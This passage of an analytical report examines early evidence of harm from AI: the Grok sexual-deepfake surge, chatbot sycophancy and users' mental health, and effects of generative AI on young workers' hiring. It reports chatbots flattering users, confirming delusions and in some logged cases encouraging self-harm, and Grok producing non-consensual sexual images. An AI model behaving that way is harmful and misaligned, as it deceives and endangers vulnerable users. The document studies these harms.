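The children's reports are closer to a count of victims. They come from a helpline through which British under-18s can ask the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) to remove or block sexual images of themselves. According to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), children have been able to mark an image as faked only since 2025, and "faked" includes ordinary photo editing. Part of the increase may come from children learning that the option exists. The number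 of reports in which analysts confirmed that the images met the legal definition of child sexual abuse also rose, from 221 in 2025 to 268 in the first half of 2026.

### Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok's account to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Requests surged on 31 December after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger and colleagues found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

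Three groups measured how many of the images were sexual:

| Who counted | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 images, published on 5 January | 53 per cent showed people in minimal clothing, and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women |
| *New York Times* | 525,000 images, sorted by two AI models with some checks by hand | At least 41 per cent, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
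| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 images | 65 per cent, or about 3 million, were sexualised images of men, women or children |

The last estimate is higher partly because it covers everyone and counts people in swimwear as well as people in sexual positions. None of these methods can determine from a picture whether the person in it had agreed. But even the lowest figure is far higher than the 43,000 videos on Mr. Deepfakes, although a video takes more effort to make than an image.

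The Center for Countering Digital Hate also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. Scaled up to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in its study period, this gives

(101/20,000) × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000.

Because the estimate is based on only 101 cases, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. The software may also have misjudged some people's ages.

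X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, X added a broader restriction on 14 January, but the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in photographs. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform. Measurement was quick, since AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) appeared within a week of the surge, but Grok could make hundreds of thousands of images a day, and people could copy each one as soon as it appeared.

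### How long the law took

| Date | Response | Months after Deeptrace's September 2019 report |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Virginia makes malicious sharing of sexual deepfakes a crime | −2 |
| May 2025 | The US TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law | 68 |
| May 2026 | The Act's removal duty takes effect | 80 |
| December 2026 | An EU ban on nudification systems takes effect | 87 |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also gave platforms a year to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This first binding federal remedy came five years and eight months after the first published count, or six years and eight months for the removal requirement. Counting from Deeptrace's first tally, in December 2018, adds nine months.

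Virginia passed its law before the report came out, so a legislature could move quickly if it wanted to. But the law punished people who shared the images and did not require websites to remove them.

Grok's surge came 75 months after the report, and the removal duty came five months after that. An earlier duty would have helped some of the women but would not have stopped the surge, because it applies only after somebody has found an image and complained. The Act also covers only nudity and sexual acts, so it probably excludes many of the bikini pictures.

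The EU's ban targets the tools used to make sexual deepfakes. In March 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament each added a prohibition to a bill that had not contained one the previous November (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The ban took effect on 2 December. Mantzarlis and Shultz (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that most of the biggest nudification sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries that day.

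Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X on 12 January 2026, less than two weeks after the surge. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open in mid-October. Ofcom has to issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before it can make a final decision against it. These steps protect firms from mistaken penalties but slow the response.

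### Weak evidence or weak incentives?

In 2019, legislators could fairly call the evidence thin. One company that sold detection software had counted videos of actresses and singers, and nobody knew how many other people were affected. Legislators had much less reason to call the evidence thin after Sensity's 2020 report on the Telegram bot.

For X, weak incentives are the better explanation. The EU's Digital Services Act already required X to look for risks from its service. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. The surge in images coincided with what X's head of product called the highest engagement in the company's history, though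 he did not mention the images. Once governments began to investigate, X cut the number of images within days.

Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions are the best response when regulators have not vigorously enforced the existing rules. The nudification sites that were still online on 2 December give her argument some support. But the Digital Services Act places its risk-assessment duty on very large platforms, so even full enforcement of that duty would not have covered small nudification sites.

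The speed of the EU's ban is harder to interpret because public anger and new evidence probably both contributed to it. Lawmakers added the ban within months of the Grok episode, after years of published warnings, which suggests that public anger gave them a reason to act. The episode also provided new evidence, since no earlier count had come close to a million images.

### What the early figures predicted

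Deeptrace's count was a good predictor of who would be targeted and what the images would be used for. Women and girls were still the main targets in 2026, and girls made up 97 per cent of the children in the AI-generated images that the IWF assessed in 2025. But it could not have been predicted from the count how common making such images would become among schoolchildren, or that a major social network would let everyone make them. The report's case study was a better guide to the future than its statistics, because Ajder and colleagues warned there that tools like DeepNude would make such images easily accessible.

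The count was published after celebrities had already been harmed, but several years before the later harm to pupils and private individuals. Unlike Meta's surveys, it was public at the time. Causation is also simpler to establish than in the earlier cases, because making and sharing the image is itself the harm, and no control group is needed to show that the software produced the image. None of these counts measures how badly the victims suffer afterwards.

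The lead time depends on what people were trying to prevent. When Deeptrace published its report, it was already too late to recall DeepNude, but X still had more than six years to add safeguards before the surge. A girl whose classmates have just made an image of her may have only minutes before somebody saves a copy.

The figures could also be misleading. In 2019 they included almost no private individuals, which looked reassuring, but the researchers had no way of identifying such people. In 2025 a regulator who followed only the IWF's count of still images would have thought the problem was shrinking, when offenders were turning to video.

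## Chatbots and users' mental health

It is much harder to show that a chatbot damaged somebody's mental health than that software made a deepfake, because many people talk to chatbots about troubles they already have. But the company that runs the chatbot can see what users write, which replies they like and how often they come back. In April 2025, OpenAI relied on such measures when it released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. It began withdrawing that version three days later.

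### The over-agreeable release

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a model's tendency to favour agreement or flattery over accuracy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces it to training. In training, the model answers many prompts, software scores each answer on several reward signals, such as correctness and safety, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

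Suppose a user asks whether to open a café that serves soggy cereal. A candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9 (these numbers are invented). The total is

reward = main signal + w × user approval,

where w is the weight on approval. If w is 0.5, the candid answer wins by 10 to 9.5. If w is 1, the flattering answer wins by 14 to 12. A user really did ask about such a café, as a joke, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

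Before the release, OpenAI tested the new version on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users to compare their ratings and usage with other people's. The users who got the new version liked it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that those users were also more likely to come back every day.

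Some of the OpenAI staff who chat with each new model before launch, a step the company informally calls a "vibe check", warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. According to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the chatbot's sycophancy. But none of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned users with bad intentions.

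OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update that had scored well. It went ahead because the users who had tried the update liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

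OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models before launch. It also promised to block a launch over problems of behaviour or personality, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good.

The testers were right this time, but that doesn't show how reliable their impressions are. They may also have felt uneasy about earlier versions that turned out to be harmless. If OpenAI recorded the testers' verdicts before every launch and compared them with what happened afterwards, it would learn how often the testers raise false alarms.

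Restoring the previous version, from late March, did not fully solve the problem either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessor. A less flattering default model, GPT-5, followed in August.

### Two month-long experiments

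OpenAI had published other evidence of a possible problem in March. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to nine conditions and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. A third typed, a third spoke to a neutral voice and a third spoke to a more expressive one. Within each group, some people chose their own topics, some got a daily personal prompt, such as what they were most grateful for, and some got a daily impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology.

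People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. Although this finding comes from a randomised trial, it is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign how much time people spent with ChatGPT. For example, a man whose partner leaves him in the second week may spend his evenings with ChatGPT because he is lonely.

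Across all participants, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly. Fang and colleagues point out that everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the changes could be due to holidays or the time of year.

The random assignment does allow comparisons between kinds of chatbot. For the same amount of daily use, people who spoke to ChatGPT were slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed. People given personal prompts were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own topics. But people with the two voice versions chatted for longer (5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text), so comparing people with equal use leaves out any effect the voice had by keeping them talking.

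The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user for 28 minutes. Some of the people whose crises newspapers later reported had used it for many hours a day.

From the trial, OpenAI's safety researchers got the idea of suggesting a break to people in very long sessions. According to MIT Media Lab's copy of the newspaper investigation *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and the idea was set aside for months. Their doubts about the evidence were reasonable, but a reminder to take a break is easy to add and remove, so it needed much less proof than a measure that would be hard to reverse.

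*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tested one suspected cause more directly, by comparing AI that sought a relationship with the user to AI that avoided one. After a month, there was no discernible difference in emotional health. The estimate was zero, with a margin of 0.05 standard deviations either way, so an average effect as large as the benefit of six weeks off Facebook (0.060) is unlikely. The relationship-seeking version made people feel better at the time, by about 2.5 percentage points, but this benefit faded with repeated use. A company that measured users' mood only straight after a chat would therefore have overestimated the benefit to them.

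### Counting people in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the share of users who showed signs of a crisis. The table lists those shares, along with numbers of people based on 800 million weekly users, ChatGPT's approximate total at the time.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
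| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. The yearly totals are also unknown. The number of people showing signs of psychosis or mania over a year could be anywhere from 560,000, if they were the same people every week, to about 29 million (52 times as many), if they were different people each week.

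When a condition is this rare, even very accurate software can be wrong about many of the people it flags. Suppose that 50 in every 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania. The software detects 40 of them, but also flags 30 of the other 99,950 by mistake. It then reports 70 in 100,000, or 0.07 per cent, although three in seven of the people it flagged show no such signs. These figures are invented, but OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect enough of the real cases.

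A single estimate also can't show whether the problem is growing. *Moral hazard*, an opinion article in DT Next, criticised OpenAI for publishing no earlier figures and called for regular reports, perhaps every quarter. OpenAI has warned that its future measurements may not be directly comparable because its methods are still changing. It could address this by also running each new method on a stored sample of old conversations.

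OpenAI reported that, on a set of difficult conversations about mental health, the share of GPT-5's answers that met the company's standards rose from 27 to 92 per cent after an update. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model will usually do better than older ones on cases chosen because the older ones failed them, even if it is no better overall.

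This objection applies less to other evidence of improvement. OpenAI estimated that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses in real conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems by 65 per cent. Clinicians also compared answers to hard cases and found 39 per cent fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, the model behind the April release. However, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. All these figures describe ChatGPT's answers. Better answers probably help users, but OpenAI did not report whether fewer users ended up in hospital.

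### Reading the conversations

In January 2026, Anthropic published a study of its own chatbot, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential to distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions.

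They found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed that a user was the target of a conspiracy or had a divine identity. In 0.048 per cent of all conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted on one. The similarity between the 0.076 per cent and OpenAI's 0.07 per cent for psychosis and mania is a coincidence, since the first is a share of conversations and the second is a share of people.

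The rate varied greatly by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of conversations about software, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. If more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall even though conversations about relationships were no safer. The delinquency rate on fixed-rate subprime mortgages similarly misled Bernanke because the mix of loans had changed.

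Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talked about can't fully explain the rise.

A change in who leaves ratings might explain part of the rise. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 50 are disempowering and many of the others are complaints about wrong answers. If the model improves and 500 of those complaints disappear, the disempowering share doubles from 5 to 10 per cent, but the number stays at 50. Partly for this reason, Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any particular model.

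They also found that users gave conversations with disempowerment potential more thumbs-ups than average, even when the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval was below average only when people had acted on Claude's advice or judgements, often because they regretted it afterwards. A company can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users recognise, but a user whom a chatbot has convinced that he is a prophet may rate it highly. This is probably also why the April release did so well in its A/B test.

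*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 users who had already come to harm, many of whom came from a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly from chats with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 features of messages and used an AI model to label the messages for these features. The model's labels matched the majority view of human readers 78 per cent of the time.

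At least 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 21 per cent implied that the chatbot was sentient. Users expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 per cent. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbots discouraged violence in 17 per cent of these cases.

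The most promising early sign in the logs is how conversations develop over time. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. They went on for more than 50 per cent longer after a chatbot implied that it was sentient. Such messages might keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation might start to talk this way. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* recommends tracking how conversations develop, because some users drift towards delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks and no single message marks the change.

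But every log came from somebody who reported harm, and most long or romantic conversations might end harmlessly. To find out, researchers would have to apply the same labels to conversations from a random sample of users and see which users came to harm. Researchers outside the companies can't draw such a sample, so Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised records of borderline cases as well as confirmed ones.

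### A rate among users is not a rate of harm

None of these figures shows how many people a chatbot has made ill. In an imaginary city of a million adults, 500 are in a mental health crisis in a given week. Half the adults use a chatbot, including 400 of the 500 in crisis, because people in crisis are more likely to turn to it. The crisis rate is 400/500,000 = 0.08 per cent among users and 100/500,000 = 0.02 per cent among everybody else. Users are four times as likely to be in crisis, even though the chatbot has harmed no one and may have prevented some crises.

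People in distress turn to chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in Germany, Britain and the United States in which roughly 25 to 50 per cent of respondents used chatbots for mental health, though some of the surveys covered only people who already used them.

Following the same people over time would help show whether heavy chatbot use or mental illness came first, but even that can mislead. Someone who is becoming manic may stay up all night talking to ChatGPT weeks before a doctor diagnoses the mania, so the heavy use would seem to have caused an illness that had already begun.

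Random assignment would separate the two explanations, and OpenAI already had the means to do this in its A/B tests. If those tests assign versions at random, the two groups of users should be equally troubled at the start, and any later difference in signs of psychosis would be due to the version they used. The company could have compared the groups on these signs as well as on their ratings.

The number of users needed in each group is roughly

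n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates under the old and new versions. The constant 7.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is none. To detect a rise from 0.07 to 0.10 per cent, n is about 148,000. Two groups of that size would be fewer than one in 2,500 of ChatGPT's weekly users. By contrast, at a rate of 0.07 per cent, a trial with 981 participants would include on average 0.7 people with such signs, so the trial by Fang and colleagues was far too small to detect an effect on psychosis.

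The software would have to analyze only users' messages, because a more flattering model's answers might otherwise change the count. The test would show only whether one version was worse than another. To measure the effect of having a chatbot at all, researchers would need a comparison group without one. They could perhaps create it by paying people to stay off chatbots, as Allcott and colleagues did with Facebook.

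### Clinical records and evidence of benefit

Psychiatrists in Denmark screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness for signs of harm from chatbots, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Futurism reports that 181 notes mentioned chatbots. The researchers identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by making delusions worse.

The 38 patients are 0.07 per cent of the 54,000, but the true share could be much higher, because a case appears only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and a member of staff wrote it down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, thinks there are probably far more cases. He also attributes part of the increase in such notes to greater awareness among staff, according to NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*. The records are also a poor measure of benefits, since a patient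 who felt better after talking to a chatbot may never have mentioned it to a psychiatrist.

Individual cases rarely have a single cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors thought the chatbot had affected the patient's behavior and engagement with treatment, but did not consider it the main cause of the psychosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, concludes that such reports can suggest how a chatbot might worsen psychosis but cannot establish that it does. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, covering 119 articles, found that problematic use correlates with symptoms of mental illness. That correlation would appear whether chatbots make people ill or people who are already ill turn to chatbots.

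The evidence of benefit is better in that some of it comes from randomised trials. Moore and colleagues cite a trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved significantly after using a therapeutic chatbot, compared with people on a waiting list. A waiting list is a fairly weak comparison, since the people on it know they are getting no help yet. The trial also tested a chatbot designed for treatment, which ChatGPT is not.

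*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, another review from 2026, makes the same distinction. It finds fairly good evidence that therapeutic chatbots provide short-term relief, but says the evidence that companion chatbots reduce loneliness is still emerging. It says dependence has been documented in some groups of users, but there is no estimate yet of how much of it chatbots cause in the whole population. Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, reports on a paper by British researchers that links emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment and worse symptoms, but also to short-term reductions in loneliness. These findings could all be true because, as with social media, a small average benefit is compatible with severe harm to a few people.

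### Deaths, lawsuits and a bankruptcy

Deaths and hospital admissions are lagging indicators, recorded only after the harm has happened. By November 2025, Hill, Valentino-DeVries and their colleagues at the *New York Times* had found nearly 50 people who went through a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The reporters could not know how many of these crises would have happened without ChatGPT.

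One of those who died was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and killed himself in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death in August. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, though this does not settle whether ChatGPT caused his death.

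OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by late November 2025. Moore and colleagues note that two legal organisations filed seven suits that month, alleging addiction and delusions as well as suicide. In December, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI replies that it has built strong protections for younger users. The states still have to prove their claims. As with the verdicts against Meta, a win would not show how many people ChatGPT had harmed.

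Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, also faced suits over the deaths of minors, including 14-year-old Sewell Setzer. The company stopped offering open-ended roleplay to under-18s and announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. A bankruptcy shows that a company is in financial trouble, but a court can approve one without deciding whether the company's product caused any deaths. In December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction and that the service would keep running.

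### How early were the signals?

The first warning came in 2020, about five years before the April release. OpenAI supplied the language model behind Replika, an app for creating AI friends, and staff saw users become dependent on the app. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that some answers contained disturbing, detailed guidance. She later said that harm to some users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." But her tests could not show how common such harm would be.

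The next signals came in March 2025, when the results on heavy users appeared and Altman and other executives received strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. OpenAI released GPT-5 about five months later. This was faster than most responses to social media or deepfakes, but too slow for people already in difficulty.

For one person, the time between early signs of harm and harm that is hard to reverse may be only a few weeks. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian, spent nearly a month believing, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcript of more than a million words. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in it.

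The signal was therefore measurable, but OpenAI was then searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, and was not yet searching for psychological distress. When Brooks reported what had happened, the support team sent generic replies, including one explaining how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. A company that searches for distress also needs enough people to respond to it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

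All these indicators are weakest as evidence of causation. There is good evidence that training on users' approval makes a model more sycophantic, but much less evidence about how many people a sycophantic model makes ill. The indicators can also overstate or understate harm. The prevalence estimates include people whom ChatGPT has not harmed, while the ratings and return visits made a bad release look good.

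The software was easy to change back, but some users had become attached to it. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, they complained that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October Altman was saying OpenAI had been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues, and the company let customers choose a friendlier personality. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. His announcement linked to a memo that set a target of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

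## Generative AI and the hiring of young workers

Economists usually look for the effects of generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Much of what the software produces is work that firms used to give to new graduates, such as first drafts, simple programs and replies to customers. If AI puts people out of work, new graduates might be among the first affected.

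According to Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower by June 2026 than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in other occupations. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers, and no widespread job losses. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap among young workers.

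### Scoring occupations for exposure

Payroll records contain job titles, but not how much of each job AI could do. Economists therefore give each occupation an exposure score.

Some scores estimate what AI could do. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors mainly use one by Eloundou and colleagues, who had the AI model GPT-4 rate the tasks listed for each occupation in O*NET, a US government database. A task counts in full if a chatbot alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if this would need extra software built around the chatbot. The score is roughly

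exposure = (F + 0.5 × H)/T,

where F is the number of tasks that count in full, H the number that count half, and T the number of tasks in the occupation.

Other scores are based on what people use AI for. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by task. Researchers can compare occupations of different sizes by dividing each occupation's share of the conversations by its share of employment.

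In an example with invented figures, a chatbot alone could halve the time receptionists spend on 10 of their 20 tasks, such as answering routine emails. Another 6 tasks, each counting half, would need extra software, and 4, such as greeting visitors, would take as long as before. Receptionists' potential exposure is therefore high, at (10 + 3)/20 = 0.65. But they make up 0.7 per cent of workers and their tasks account for 0.07 per cent of conversations with Claude, so their score for use is 0.1, a tenth of the average. Their employers may forbid them to paste clients' details into a chatbot. Or the employers may have bought an automated phone system, in which case AI is replacing receptionists without leaving any trace in Claude's records.

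A score of potential exposure can be calculated before firms have changed anything, which helps with early warning, but it can mislead as badly as Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent. A score based on use becomes available later and depends on who uses one company's chatbot. The choice made little difference in the payroll study. The economists tried five other measures, and on all of them employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed occupations fell by 10 to 13 per cent.

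### What the payroll records show

ADP runs the payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million Americans. The study follows firms that appear in its records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The economists ranked occupations by exposure and divided them into five groups. After November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The shortfall is therefore

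1 − 0.89/1.10 = 19 per cent.

Experienced workers are a useful comparison because a slump in accountancy, say, should hurt older accountants as well as new ones.

The study's headline figure was 13 per cent in the first version, in August 2025, and 16 per cent that November. These figures are not directly comparable with the later 19 per cent, because they came from a different method, which compared workers within the same firm. On the simpler measure behind the 19 per cent figure, the shortfall grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026.

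The within-firm method deals with the possibility that young people in exposed occupations happened to work for firms that were doing badly. In simplified form, its equation is

log(expected number of young workers) = a + b + c.

The term a has one value for each firm in each month, so it absorbs anything that affects the whole firm, such as losing a big customer. The term b accounts for each firm's usual mix of occupations. The remaining term, c, measures how employment in each exposure group changed over time compared with other groups in the same firm.

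In the 2026 version, these estimates still point to a decline among young workers in exposed occupations, but their precision varies with the sample. They also changed more than the simple figures when the economists improved their data processing. So although the headline number has grown, the evidence against this explanation is less secure.

### Why hiring moves first

A firm that thinks AI might do some of its junior work can leave vacancies unfilled. This costs less than dismissing people, and the firm can start hiring again if AI works less well than expected. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that hiring of young workers may also fall because AI is better at replacing knowledge people learn from textbooks than knowledge they acquire through experience.

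Employment takes time to fall after a firm cuts hiring. Suppose a firm has 100 junior analysts. Each year 30 per cent of them leave or are promoted, and the firm hires 30 replacements. If it cuts hiring to 20 a year, hiring falls by a third immediately, but the firm still has 70 + 20 = 90 juniors after one year and 83 after two. The number eventually settles at 20/0.3, or about 67.

Total employment hides the change even longer. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 per cent of the payroll sample, and about 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. An 11 per cent fall among these workers therefore lowers total employment by less than

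0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11 = 0.6 per cent,

spread over more than three years in which total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent.

The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, so the gap comes from hiring, as it did for young Germans in manufacturing. An Irish government report also found that AI had affected hiring more than existing workers, according to Gizmodo's *AI Is Starting to Show an Impact in Early Career Jobs*. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a study of unemployment claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

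Hiring figures can exaggerate the loss of jobs, because firms have fewer vacancies to fill when fewer people leave. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, uses administrative records of when French workers' jobs start and end. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. Firms now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year in the exposed occupations. But departures also fell, by 23 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 6 per cent in the least exposed.

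If French firms used to hire 30 young people and lose 30 each year for every 100 they employed (an invented figure), they would now hire 21.6 and lose 23.1 in the most exposed occupations. Their young workforce in those occupations would shrink by about 1.5 per cent a year, despite the 28 per cent fall in hiring. Bergeaud and colleagues also used a survey of firms and found no significant difference in total employment between firms reporting intensive AI use and other firms.

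None of this helps someone looking for a first job. People with permanent contracts keep them longer, and there are fewer openings for everyone else.

### Evidence that disagrees

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that the agency used labour force surveys to compare the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. Among workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4.0 to 3.3 per cent in jobs with low exposure, and from 3.2 to 3.0 per cent in jobs where AI seemed more likely to replace people. The difference-in-differences method from the Facebook study gives

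(3.0 − 3.2) − (3.3 − 4.0) = +0.5 percentage points,

so hiring held up better in the more vulnerable jobs. The age group includes teenagers with jobs in shops and restaurants, and tariffs and swings in immigration also affected hiring, so this does not show that AI protected anyone. But an analyst who watched only the fall in youth hiring might have blamed AI for a decline that was larger where AI could do least. The Bank of Canada's *Les premiers signes d’un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l’IA* also sees little evidence of a large effect, though it finds hints that some people have more trouble getting work in the most exposed occupations.

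In Denmark, the economists Humlum and Vestergaard studied chatbot use directly instead of inferring it from job titles. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They estimated the effects by comparing workers whose employers had different chatbot policies, and could rule out any change in earnings or hours larger than about 1 per cent. This is good evidence that chatbots had not yet had much effect on people who had jobs. It is less informative about graduates who had not been hired, and AI has improved a great deal since 2024.

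The Budget Lab at Yale tracks how quickly the mix of occupations in the United States is changing. One way to measure this is to add up the changes in each occupation's share of employment:

D = ½ × the sum of |share now − share at the start|.

The lab's first report, in October 2025, found no discernible disruption since ChatGPT's release. This is consistent with the payroll study. If AI had removed 0.6 per cent of all jobs, all in exposed occupations, D would have risen by at most about 0.6 percentage points, which could easily go unnoticed among ordinary changes in the economy.

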